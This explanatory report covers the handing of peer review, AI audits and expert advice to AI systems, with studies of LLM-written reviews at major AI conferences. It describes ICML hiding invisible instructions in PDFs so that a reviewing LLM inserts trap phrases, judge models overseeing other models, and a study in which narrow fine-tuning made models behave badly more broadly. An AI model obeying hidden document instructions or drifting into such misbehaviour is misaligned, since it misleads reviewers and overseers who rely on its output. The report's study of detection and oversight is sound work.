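# Handing expert review, audit and advice on AI to AI systems

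## What expert oversight of AI does, and how it passes to AI by degrees

In expert oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), specialists examine AI research, companies and models on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. Peer reviewers vet research papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Auditors check companies' safety claims, and scientists on advisory panels tell governments which risks deserve attention. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. Delegation means letting an AI system do part or all of an assessment that a human expert used to do.

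The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. If asked for the weak points of a forty-page paper, an LLM will produce something that looks a lot like a referee's report. That text may not do what a referee's report is meant to do, so it helps to look first at what human experts do.

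### Three experts at work

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained existing LLMs a little further on examples of insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The journal's *Peer Review File* records the referees' responses. One found the result surprising and important, complained that the paper undersold its most interesting aspects, and recommended acceptance after a revision. Another called the observations "original, but of questionable significance" and asked for training data from other subjects, more test questions and some evaluation of defences. That referee still had substantial reservations after the revision. The researchers answered point by point and ran one new experiment. The editor relied on the referees'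 advice to make a decision, and later readers who will never rerun the experiments rely on it too.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how auditors would examine the companies that build the most capable AI models. The auditor interviews staff and gets access to material that outsiders never see, such as model internals, training processes and governance records. The auditor's report states what was examined, what the auditor concluded and how much confidence the conclusion deserves. The company's board and executives read the full report, as regulators sometimes do, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers then act on it. Much of this is still a proposal. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious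 deception by the company, which is not yet feasible. Even so, the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

One example of a government adviser is a member of the European Union's scientific panel on AI. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts in June 2026. They advise national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models. The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's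 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can do this if a simple majority of members agrees that there is reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Office can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures.

### What makes oversight good

The quality of oversight has four parts: how well an assessment finds real faults, how well it avoids false alarms, how independent it is of what it assesses, and whether it leads to correction.

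The first two are rates. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, 10 of which contain a serious error. A reviewer reads all 100 papers and reports errors in 16.

| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed papers | 7 | 3 |
| 90 sound papers | 9 | 81 |

The miss rate is the share of real faults that the reviewer fails to report, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers that the reviewer wrongly reports as faulty, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 10%, 9 of the reviewer's 16 fault reports are wrong, because sound papers far outnumber flawed ones. When faults are rarer, a larger share of the reports are wrong, and more of an expert's time goes into clearing sound papers. If only 2 of the 100 papers were flawed and both rates stayed the same, about seven in eight reports would be wrong.

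Lowering the miss rate also tends to raise the false-alarm rate, and vice versa. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection problem, in which an overseer collects cues until there are enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who steps in on weaker evidence misses less but raises more false alarms. At the extreme, a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but raises a false alarm on every sound case.

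A miss rate is of little use without a false-alarm rate. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested their AI reviewer on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors. One ordinary pass of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model missed about 45% of the errors, while the full tool, which splits a paper into parts and spends more computation on the hard ones, missed about 10%. But every paper in the set was flawed, so the test could not yield a false-alarm rate for sound papers. The researchers give an example of the work false alarms can create. If a model lists 10 possible problems per pass and has a 10% chance of catching the critical one, then after ten passes a person has to check about 100 suggestions to find one real error.

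Independence is harder to quantify. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor. Members of the EU panel publish declarations of interest. These measures are meant to make a verdict of "no serious faults found" informative, which it is only if the assessors would have reported any fault they found.

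Experts who find a fault usually depend on somebody else to correct it. A journal's referees, for example, advise an editor, who makes the decision. If the EU panel wants documents from a developer, a third of its members must back the request, and artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that the AI Office may still refuse it. The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI has no role in setting or enforcing rules, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The American auditors will work within a scheme that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulatory. Experts can still move people who do have power by giving a well-founded warning, but finding a fault doesn't ensure that it gets corrected. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them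 the means to prevent it.

### Five degrees of delegation

Jayaram and colleagues propose a scale for AI in peer review, modelled partly on the levels used for self-driving cars. It sorts cases by the AI's role, from a tool for authors, to a tool for reviewers, to a supporting reviewer, to total automation. For assessing the quality of oversight, it is more useful to sort cases by what the human still knows first-hand, which gives five degrees.

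| Degree | What the AI does | What the human still knows first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Helps the expert read or write | The whole item, as far as the expert reads it |
| 2. Added report | Writes its own assessment beside the experts' | The whole item, plus the AI's report on it |
| 3. Screening | Sorts every item and passes some on | Only the items passed on |
| 4. Decision | Decides every item, while people check samples | Only the sample |
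| 5. AI checking AI | One system decides and another checks it | The checker's reports, and no items unless someone goes looking |

Under assistance, the expert remains responsible for everything and in principle sees everything, but in practice the expert's attention shifts. Jayaram and colleagues point out that a reviewer with an AI draft may end up verifying the draft instead of the paper. Experts did not check every line before AI assistance either. The same researchers note that proofs submitted to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rarely get a complete check from anyone.

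*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes the clearest case of an added report, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, so even if it was poor, at least two people had still read the paper. Of the 5,834 responses to a survey, 54% called the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

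Screening removes that protection for at least part of what is being reviewed. Agents4Science, a venue for papers with AI agents as their main authors, had three LLM reviewers score 253 submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged 4 or more went to human experts, who accepted 48 and turned down 31. The experts could therefore correct scores that were too high but not scores that were too low, because the other 174 papers never reached them. If the LLMs screened out a good paper, the experts' review would not have revealed it. The problem is worse when a screen looks for faults instead of merit, as when an AI system flags suspicious records in an audit, because the faults it misses are in the records that experts don't see. *When AI reviews science* (2026) nonetheless treats automated screening as the natural first stage of AI peer review, under editorial oversight. *Change the Funnel,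 Not Who May Submit* is more careful and makes its own AI gate optional, because some conferences will not let an AI reject papers.

Once the AI decides and people check only samples, they can easily miss its mistakes. If an AI reviewer has the same rates as the human one in the 100-paper example, it passes 84 papers, 3 of them flawed. A person who rereads 10 of those 84, chosen at random, and never makes a mistake still has a 68% chance of seeing none of the three, and would then reasonably conclude that the system works. Larger samples help, but they take up the time that delegation was meant to save. Checking everything can also work badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with the relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many went through the answers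 one by one and found this both ineffective and frustrating.

In the last degree, a second AI system oversees the first. The second system is often a judge model, an AI model (usually an LLM) that takes the output of a person or another model, along with instructions for marking it, and returns a score or verdict. Jayaram and colleagues used one in the test described above. Their tool reviewed each paper, and an LLM grader decided whether the review had caught the known error. One of the researchers then audited every grade, which is manageable for 26 papers but would not be for 26,000. At that scale, the obvious way to save work would be to drop the audit, but the people in charge would then know only that the two systems agreed, and very little about the papers.

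### Why the shift is gradual, and why AI is a special case

AI can take over expert review in small steps, without anyone deciding to replace the experts. A referee who already uses an LLM to summarise a paper gives up little control by letting it draft the report, and the same is true of a conference that already prints an AI review beside the human ones and then adds a score to it, which Jayaram and colleagues list as a separate half-step. Once every paper has a score, organisers can save a lot of work by leaving the lowest-scoring ones unread, and they need the time because submissions to AI conferences are growing so fast. People compare each step with the one before it and rarely with the starting point. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, expects practitioners to delegate more tasks as AI systems improve, and Jayaram and colleagues anticipate a "gradual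 shift" towards AI as a technical reviewer under human supervision.

Moving slowly lets organisers test each step before they take the next, but the test gets harder along the way. While people and AI systems read the same papers, anyone can compare their judgements. Once AI systems begin screening, people no longer read the rejected papers, so there are no human judgements to compare with unless the organisers send some of those papers to people.

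Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures automated wherever feasible, partly for consistency and partly because a company's systems change faster than an annual inspection can follow. They also suggest using AI to summarize information too sensitive to share with auditors directly. This is a sensible way to protect confidentiality, but it means auditors would learn about the most sensitive matters only through a model's summary.

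All of this could happen in any profession that takes up AI. Assessing AI is different because the assessor may be the same kind of system as the thing it assesses. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Such a tool can be wrong, but not because it shares a fault with what it assesses. An LLM that grades another LLM may well have learned from similar text by similar methods, so it is poorly placed to notice faults they share. This casts doubt on the independence that auditors protect with disclosure rules and waiting periods, and financial disclosures would not reveal the problem.

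In the *Nature* paper, for example, the main results came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the judge model that scored the answers for misalignment was also GPT-4o. The two referees disagreed about whether this mattered. The one who recommended acceptance thought automated scoring was reasonable, given how reliable the leading models had become. The other said that LLM judges show biases, and wanted the judge compared with other judges and with human markers. The researchers replied that they had tested the judge on a different model, instructed to act either maliciously or helpfully, and that the judge had told the two apart. They had also read answers themselves and broadly agreed with the scores, with some failures. The test was easy and shows little about how the judge handles borderline answers. It was probably enough for the paper's central claim, because the worst answers were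 plainly bad to any human reader. An assessment that depended on an exact rate of misbehaviour would have needed the human comparison that the second referee asked for.

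## How AI came to write peer reviews at AI conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers as journals do in other fields. Three of the most prestigious are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Each paper usually goes to three or four reviewers, who each score it and write a report. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then weighs the reports and recommends a decision.

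Reviewers are mostly volunteers, and they have far more to read than they used to. ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). To find enough reviewers, ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's papers. A chatbot can draft a passable review in a minute, which tempts researchers who have several papers to review before a deadline.

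### Unofficial use at ICLR 2024

ICLR publishes every review, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can study them. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. They also ran it on reviews from the 2018 to 2023 conferences, which were written before ChatGPT came out, so any review it flagged there was a false alarm. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that reviewers had AI help with at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews. The true share was probably higher, because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

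The researchers then compared reviews of the same paper and found that AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale. To see whether this affected decisions, they took papers with exactly one AI-assisted review and matched each to a paper on a similar topic that had only human reviews and nearly identical scores. Among borderline papers, 73.6% of those with only human reviews were accepted, and an AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by 4.9 percentage points.

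Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users simply drew better papers, but the people who turn to AI may be more lenient anyway, perhaps because they are busy or unsure of the subject. GPTZero also can't distinguish a reviewer who had an LLM fix the grammar from one who let it form the opinion. The reviews date from late 2023, and the models of that time are long out of date, so the size of the bias is mostly of historical interest. It still matters that reviewers used AI for about one review in six before ICLR had offered them any AI tool.

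### An official tool at ICLR 2025

A year later the organisers themselves introduced an AI tool, which commented on the reviews but did not judge the papers (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the tool read it alongside the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two LLMs drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. The suggestions went to the reviewer only if they passed further automated checks, and the reviewer could ignore them.

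The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews, about half of the total, and 18,946 of these received feedback. Most of the others were good enough not to need any. Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group, so roughly a third of the revisions would probably have happened anyway.

Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the sample came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, and revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been made longer without adding any useful information. The feedback had no significant effect on acceptance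 rates, as one would expect from a tool that worked on the wording of reviews.

Help with a review's wording was hard to separate from help with its content, though. Thakkar and colleagues did not design the tool to suggest new ideas. Yet in one of their examples, a reviewer had complained that a paper dealt only with image classification, and the tool proposed two questions about adapting the method to other visual tasks. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, so the researchers under review faced questions that an LLM had written, under a human reviewer's name. No harm came of it, but the reviewer had delegated a little judgement to the LLM, which nobody had planned.

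In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Forty of the 51 intended to revise their reviews and 29 did. Experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes. Those who revised mostly added explanations or tidied their phrasing. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Others found the advice redundant, and one called it useless. On average, respondents didn't feel less responsible for their reviews. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers, and their respondents revised at about twice the rate seen in the experiment, so the sample probably over-represents people who engaged with the tool.

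### Pangram's screening of ICLR 2026

The next round of ICLR reviews drew complaints from authors. Graham Neubig, an AI researcher, had received wordy reports full of bullet points and requests for analyses that reviewers in the field don't normally ask for. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan every paper and review for AI-generated text, according to Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). Pangram Labs, a New York company, took up the offer and screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews.

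The company published its results in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Its software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-written and detected some AI involvement, including light editing, in more than half. Each paper had about four reviews. If the fully AI-written reviews were distributed at random, roughly six in ten papers would have had at least one, and one in five would have had two or more.

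Pangram sells AI detectors, and Emi ends by urging conferences to use them, so the check on its software's accuracy matters. The company ran the same model on ICLR's reviews from 2022, which were written before ChatGPT's release. The model labelled none of them fully AI-written and wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 lightly AI-edited. With error rates that low, mistakes about purely human text cannot explain the 15,899 reviews it flagged.

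But none of the 2022 reviews were written by a person and then polished by an LLM. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled such reviews as LLM-written. So some of Pangram's 21% may come from reviewers who read the paper, formed a view and asked a chatbot to turn their notes into prose. Emi argues that reviewers were handing over their judgement too, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and rewording alone should leave scores unchanged. This is suggestive, but as with the 2024 evidence, reviewers who let a chatbot write for them may be more generous to begin with. Unlike Russo Latona and colleagues, Emi also averaged scores without comparing reviews of the same paper.

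ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. After the complaints, ICLR announced that it would use detectors to flag suspicious reviews and have area chairs judge them. Reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. Punishing bad content avoids having to prove who wrote it. But a bland AI review with no factual errors would probably go unpunished, even if nobody had read the paper.

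### Two policies at ICML 2026

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026 it tried two policies side by side. The conservative policy prohibited LLMs at every stage. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or draft the review.

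For 29% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the conservative policy. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one, and half would accept either. ICML did not impose the ban on anyone who preferred the permissive policy, so the reviewers who broke the ban had agreed to it beforehand.

To catch reviewers who used LLMs despite a ban, ICML's organisers hid instructions in the papers' PDFs. Human readers couldn't see them, but they told an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, the phrases were drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every match. The paper estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban. This method identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of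 these, 398 were reviewing in return for submitting their own papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

Agarwal and colleagues say they were judging only the broken promise, not the quality of the flagged reviews. They also admit the trap was easy to get around. It might catch only people who gave the PDF to an LLM and pasted the answer straight into the form.

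An anonymous survey in July 2026, after the reviewing had finished, gives an idea of how many violators ICML missed. It drew 1,486 responses and excluded the people ICML had caught. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of respondents under the conservative policy had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules forbade. About a quarter had brainstormed feedback or questions with an LLM, 16% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% had asked one for strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used one to check the paper's technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention.

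People who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed the workload or said they hadn't known which uses were acceptable. One had sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". That reviewer's judgement was no longer independent, though it may well have been better as a result.

### The experiment and its null result

The two policies also allowed a randomised experiment. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, moved a random 10% to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one.

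| Average per paper | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chair's quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage. Everything else was practically the same under both policies.

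A paper under the permissive policy could still have reviewers working under the ban, which makes this comparison less clear. The researchers therefore also randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either, and compared scores on 940 papers reviewed by both groups. Scores again hardly differed, with a gap of 0.002 points (95% confidence interval about −0.07 to +0.07).

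Using an LLM could still change how a reviewer scores a paper, because the experiment randomised the policy, not LLM use, and many people in both groups used LLMs. If using an LLM shifts a reviewer's score by *d* points, and the permissive policy raises the share of reviewers who use one by *p*, the average score moves by *p* × *d*. So if the average moved by at most 0.07, *d* could be as large as 0.07 divided by *p*.

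The available estimates of *p* differ widely. Kim and colleagues ran samples of the reviews through Pangram's software, which classed 48% as human-written among reviewers randomised to the ban and 35% among those randomised to the permissive policy. The 13-point gap makes *p* about 0.13, in which case the experiment can't rule out that LLM use shifts a score by more than half a point on the six-point scale. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using an LLM. That makes *p* about 0.69, in which case the experiment rules out a shift much above a tenth of a point.

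The true figure is probably between these two estimates. Reviewers have a reason to hide forbidden use even in an anonymous survey, and many respondents had chosen their policy, so 0.69 is probably too high. Pangram's figure may be too low, because someone who uses an LLM only to understand a paper leaves no trace of it in the review. The bias that Russo Latona and colleagues found at ICLR 2024 is about 0.08 points on a six-point scale, and the ICML experiment could not have ruled out a bias of that size under either estimate.

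Kim and colleagues rightly point out that the policies changed how much people used LLMs, so the null result can't simply mean that everyone ignored the rules. One natural reading is that limited help with reading and phrasing leaves most verdicts unchanged. But the experiment had no group that reliably avoided AI and none that handed whole reviews over to it. It compared a ban with a permission, neither of which fully controlled how reviewers used AI. The result is good evidence that an organiser's choice between these two rules will barely affect average scores or the acceptance rate, but it doesn't show whether AI-written reviews are as good as human ones.

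The measures have limits too. Two policies can accept the same share of papers without accepting the same papers. According to one chair's account, *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, area chairs did not know which policy applied to each paper, so their ratings of review quality were probably fair. But those ratings measure only how useful a review looks to a busy area chair. Nobody counted the errors reviewers in each group found or missed, so the experiment doesn't show how often they missed errors.

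NeurIPS has designed an experiment for 2026 to study how LLM assistance affects peer reviews. It assigns each paper on a participating reviewer's list to one of three conditions: no assistance, open-ended use of an LLM built into the reviewing site, or use of the same LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The site logs everything reviewers type and everything the LLM returns, so the researchers won't have to infer use of that LLM from the text or from people's memories. Because the same reviewer can work under different conditions, the researchers can also separate the effect of the tool from the habits of people who like using it.

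The remaining weak point is the unassisted condition, because a reviewer can open a private chatbot in another window. The NeurIPS handbook forbids sharing submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs", but ICML's experience suggests that some people will do it anyway. Reviewers and authors also have to volunteer, and volunteers may be more scrupulous than most. Only the experiment's design is public so far.

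### Delegation without a decision

Other official trials have been similarly careful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 pilot labelled its AI reviews and added them to the human ones. ICML gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline and kept it out of the review process. *Study Details* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) describes a comparison of the usefulness and accuracy of AI-written reports for EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing. In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported going further with some kind of pilot of fully automated, labelled reviews, and 30% opposed it.

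Individual reviewers were already using LLMs at ICLR 2024, a year before the organisers introduced their cautious tool. At ICML 2026, many reviewers kept using LLMs after agreeing to stop. Each reviewer made a private decision about a few papers, but together those decisions delegated part of peer review to LLMs before the conferences had decided whether to do so.

Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, are also using LLMs. ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used one. Of the 72 who described what they did, almost half had used it to combine the views of different reviewers, which is a central part of an area chair's job. Russo Latona and colleagues had worried about this use in 2024, because a paper has several reviews but only one summary by an area chair, so there is no second summary to offset a mistake.

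A conference that openly delegates reviewing to AI, as AAAI did, can still guarantee that a certain number of people read each paper. It loses that guarantee when reviewers privately use AI to write their reviews. A paper recorded as having four human reviews may have only three or two, and the conference's records won't show which papers are affected.

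## How AI reviews compare with human reviews

How much it matters that an LLM secretly wrote a review depends partly on the review's quality. Several teams have compared AI reviews with human ones, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. There is plenty of evidence that people like AI reviews, a fair amount on how often the criticisms are correct, and very little on whether the reviews lead to better decisions.

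### How the AAAI-26 system wrote a review

The largest trial so far is the AAAI-26 pilot. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 committee members. Biswas reports that the AI system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at under a dollar each. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

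Earlier studies had found that simply asking an LLM for a review gives poor results, so the organisers split the job into steps. Software first converted each PDF into text with the equations and tables marked up, because the model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had misread both when it worked from the PDF alone. GPT-5 then received both versions and went through the paper in five stages:

- **Story:** does the paper address a real gap in earlier work, and does the evidence support its main claim?
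- **Presentation:** can a researcher in the field follow it?
- **Evaluations:** are the comparisons, data and statistics good enough? The model could run Python code to check.
- **Correctness:** do the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables hold up? The model could run code here too.
- **Significance:** how does the paper compare with closely related published work, which the model looked up on the web?

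Each stage built on the results of the earlier ones. The model then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. A smaller model checked the final reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected whatever it flagged. The smaller model never saw the papers, so it could not have caught mistaken criticisms. The organisers also inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before processing the rest.

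This system rarely got a reference wrong, whereas older LLMs were notorious for inventing them. The organisers ran the 1,356 references in 100 randomly chosen reviews through a checking program and looked up the ten it flagged. They found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

### What readers think of AI reviews

After the reviews came out, AAAI asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews and the rest human ones. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader had not considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three, because respondents thought they put too much stress on minor issues (a gap of 0.38 points), made more technical errors (0.22) and gave slightly more wrong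 or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI was bad at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

These ratings may be biased in the AI's favour. Responding was voluntary, and everyone knew which review was the AI's. The AI reviews also gave no scores, so authors had no low score to resent. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

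King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with unusually good human reviewers. They used 124 papers submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before journal submission. Experts in each field choose the reviewers, who are well paid and know that good reviews will probably bring them more work. The papers received 134 human reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated their review's quality as high or very high.

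Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no outside tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. Because an AI judge might favor AI prose, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and had former editors of major journals judge a sample of pairs blind. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion measured, although the researchers had expected them to win in only some areas.

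Two comparisons of AI and human reviews at medical journals point in opposite directions. In one, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles with the human reviewers' reports. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reports raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

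Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to review 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Two investigators rewrote these reviews and the 77 original human reviews in a single format to disguise their origin, and two editors scored them all blind on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The difference was largest for balance and precision, while politeness scores were about the same.

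These results conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. The *BMJ Open* comparison was about the range of points a review raises. The cardiology editors scored each quality 0, 1 or 2, so a review that made a few sound points in a balanced way could get full marks even if a human report raised a much wider range of points.

The age of the models probably matters too. Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, gave 300 ophthalmology manuscripts to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 with a two-sentence prompt. Human reviewers scored far higher for detail and critical analysis, and both models brought up "novelty", "sample size" and "clarity" in at least half of their reviews, whatever the paper. These results fairly represent what a careless reviewer using a 2024 chatbot would have submitted, but they are weak evidence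 about newer models with better instructions.

### How often AI criticisms are right

People can like a review that is often wrong. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors private feedback before the submission deadlines of STOC and ICML. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed 124 of the STOC authors and found that 97% would use the tool again, but only 56% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

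Those answers are compatible. Authors know their own papers, so they can quickly dismiss false criticisms, and finding one real bug makes up for a lot of wasted minutes. An area chair who has only skimmed the paper can't tell false criticisms from real ones as easily, so the same review could help an author and mislead the person who decides on the paper.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether reviewers' criticisms are correct. The researchers recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which have since been superseded. The models could read each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web. They reviewed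 the manuscripts from before peer review, and the researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models could not find the published versions or the human reviews.

The scientists, each working in or near their own subfield, judged whether a criticism was correct, then how significant it was, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

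| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Significance of the correct ones (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

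About 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' points were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer and 21% for the worst. The AI reviewers' correct points tended to matter more than the humans'. GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on the combined measure in the last column, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer.

But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the average human review made about nine. A human who also lists small points lowers their average without making the review less useful. In total, 544 criticisms by the best human reviewers passed all three tests, compared with 259 by GPT-5.2. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2's matched or beat the best human's on 49% of papers.

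The significance scores are also the least reliable in the table. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for its correctness. The raters could probably also tell which reviews were AI-written, because the AI criticisms came in a fixed format of claims, quotations and comments.

In their written remarks, the scientists most often complained that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field regards as normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to release it. An outsider might reasonably side with GPT-5.2, since a field's norms can be bad ones. Other errors were misreadings. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that an air-pollution paper had failed to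 correct for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes that correction in eight lines and an equation.

The AI reviewers also did work that human reviewers tend to skip. GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with the submitted code and found that a reader could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

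King and Worthington report a much better result for AI. They checked the claims in each review against the manuscript and found that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, and no invented sources. Newer models may explain part of the difference, as Claude Opus 4.8 came out after all three models in the 45-scientist study. The human baselines also differ. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared AI with the best reviewer of each paper. The scientists chose that reviewer after rating the criticisms, so the reviewer's scores were bound to look good. A typical human reviewer in that study would fall between the best and the worst, about where the AI models were.

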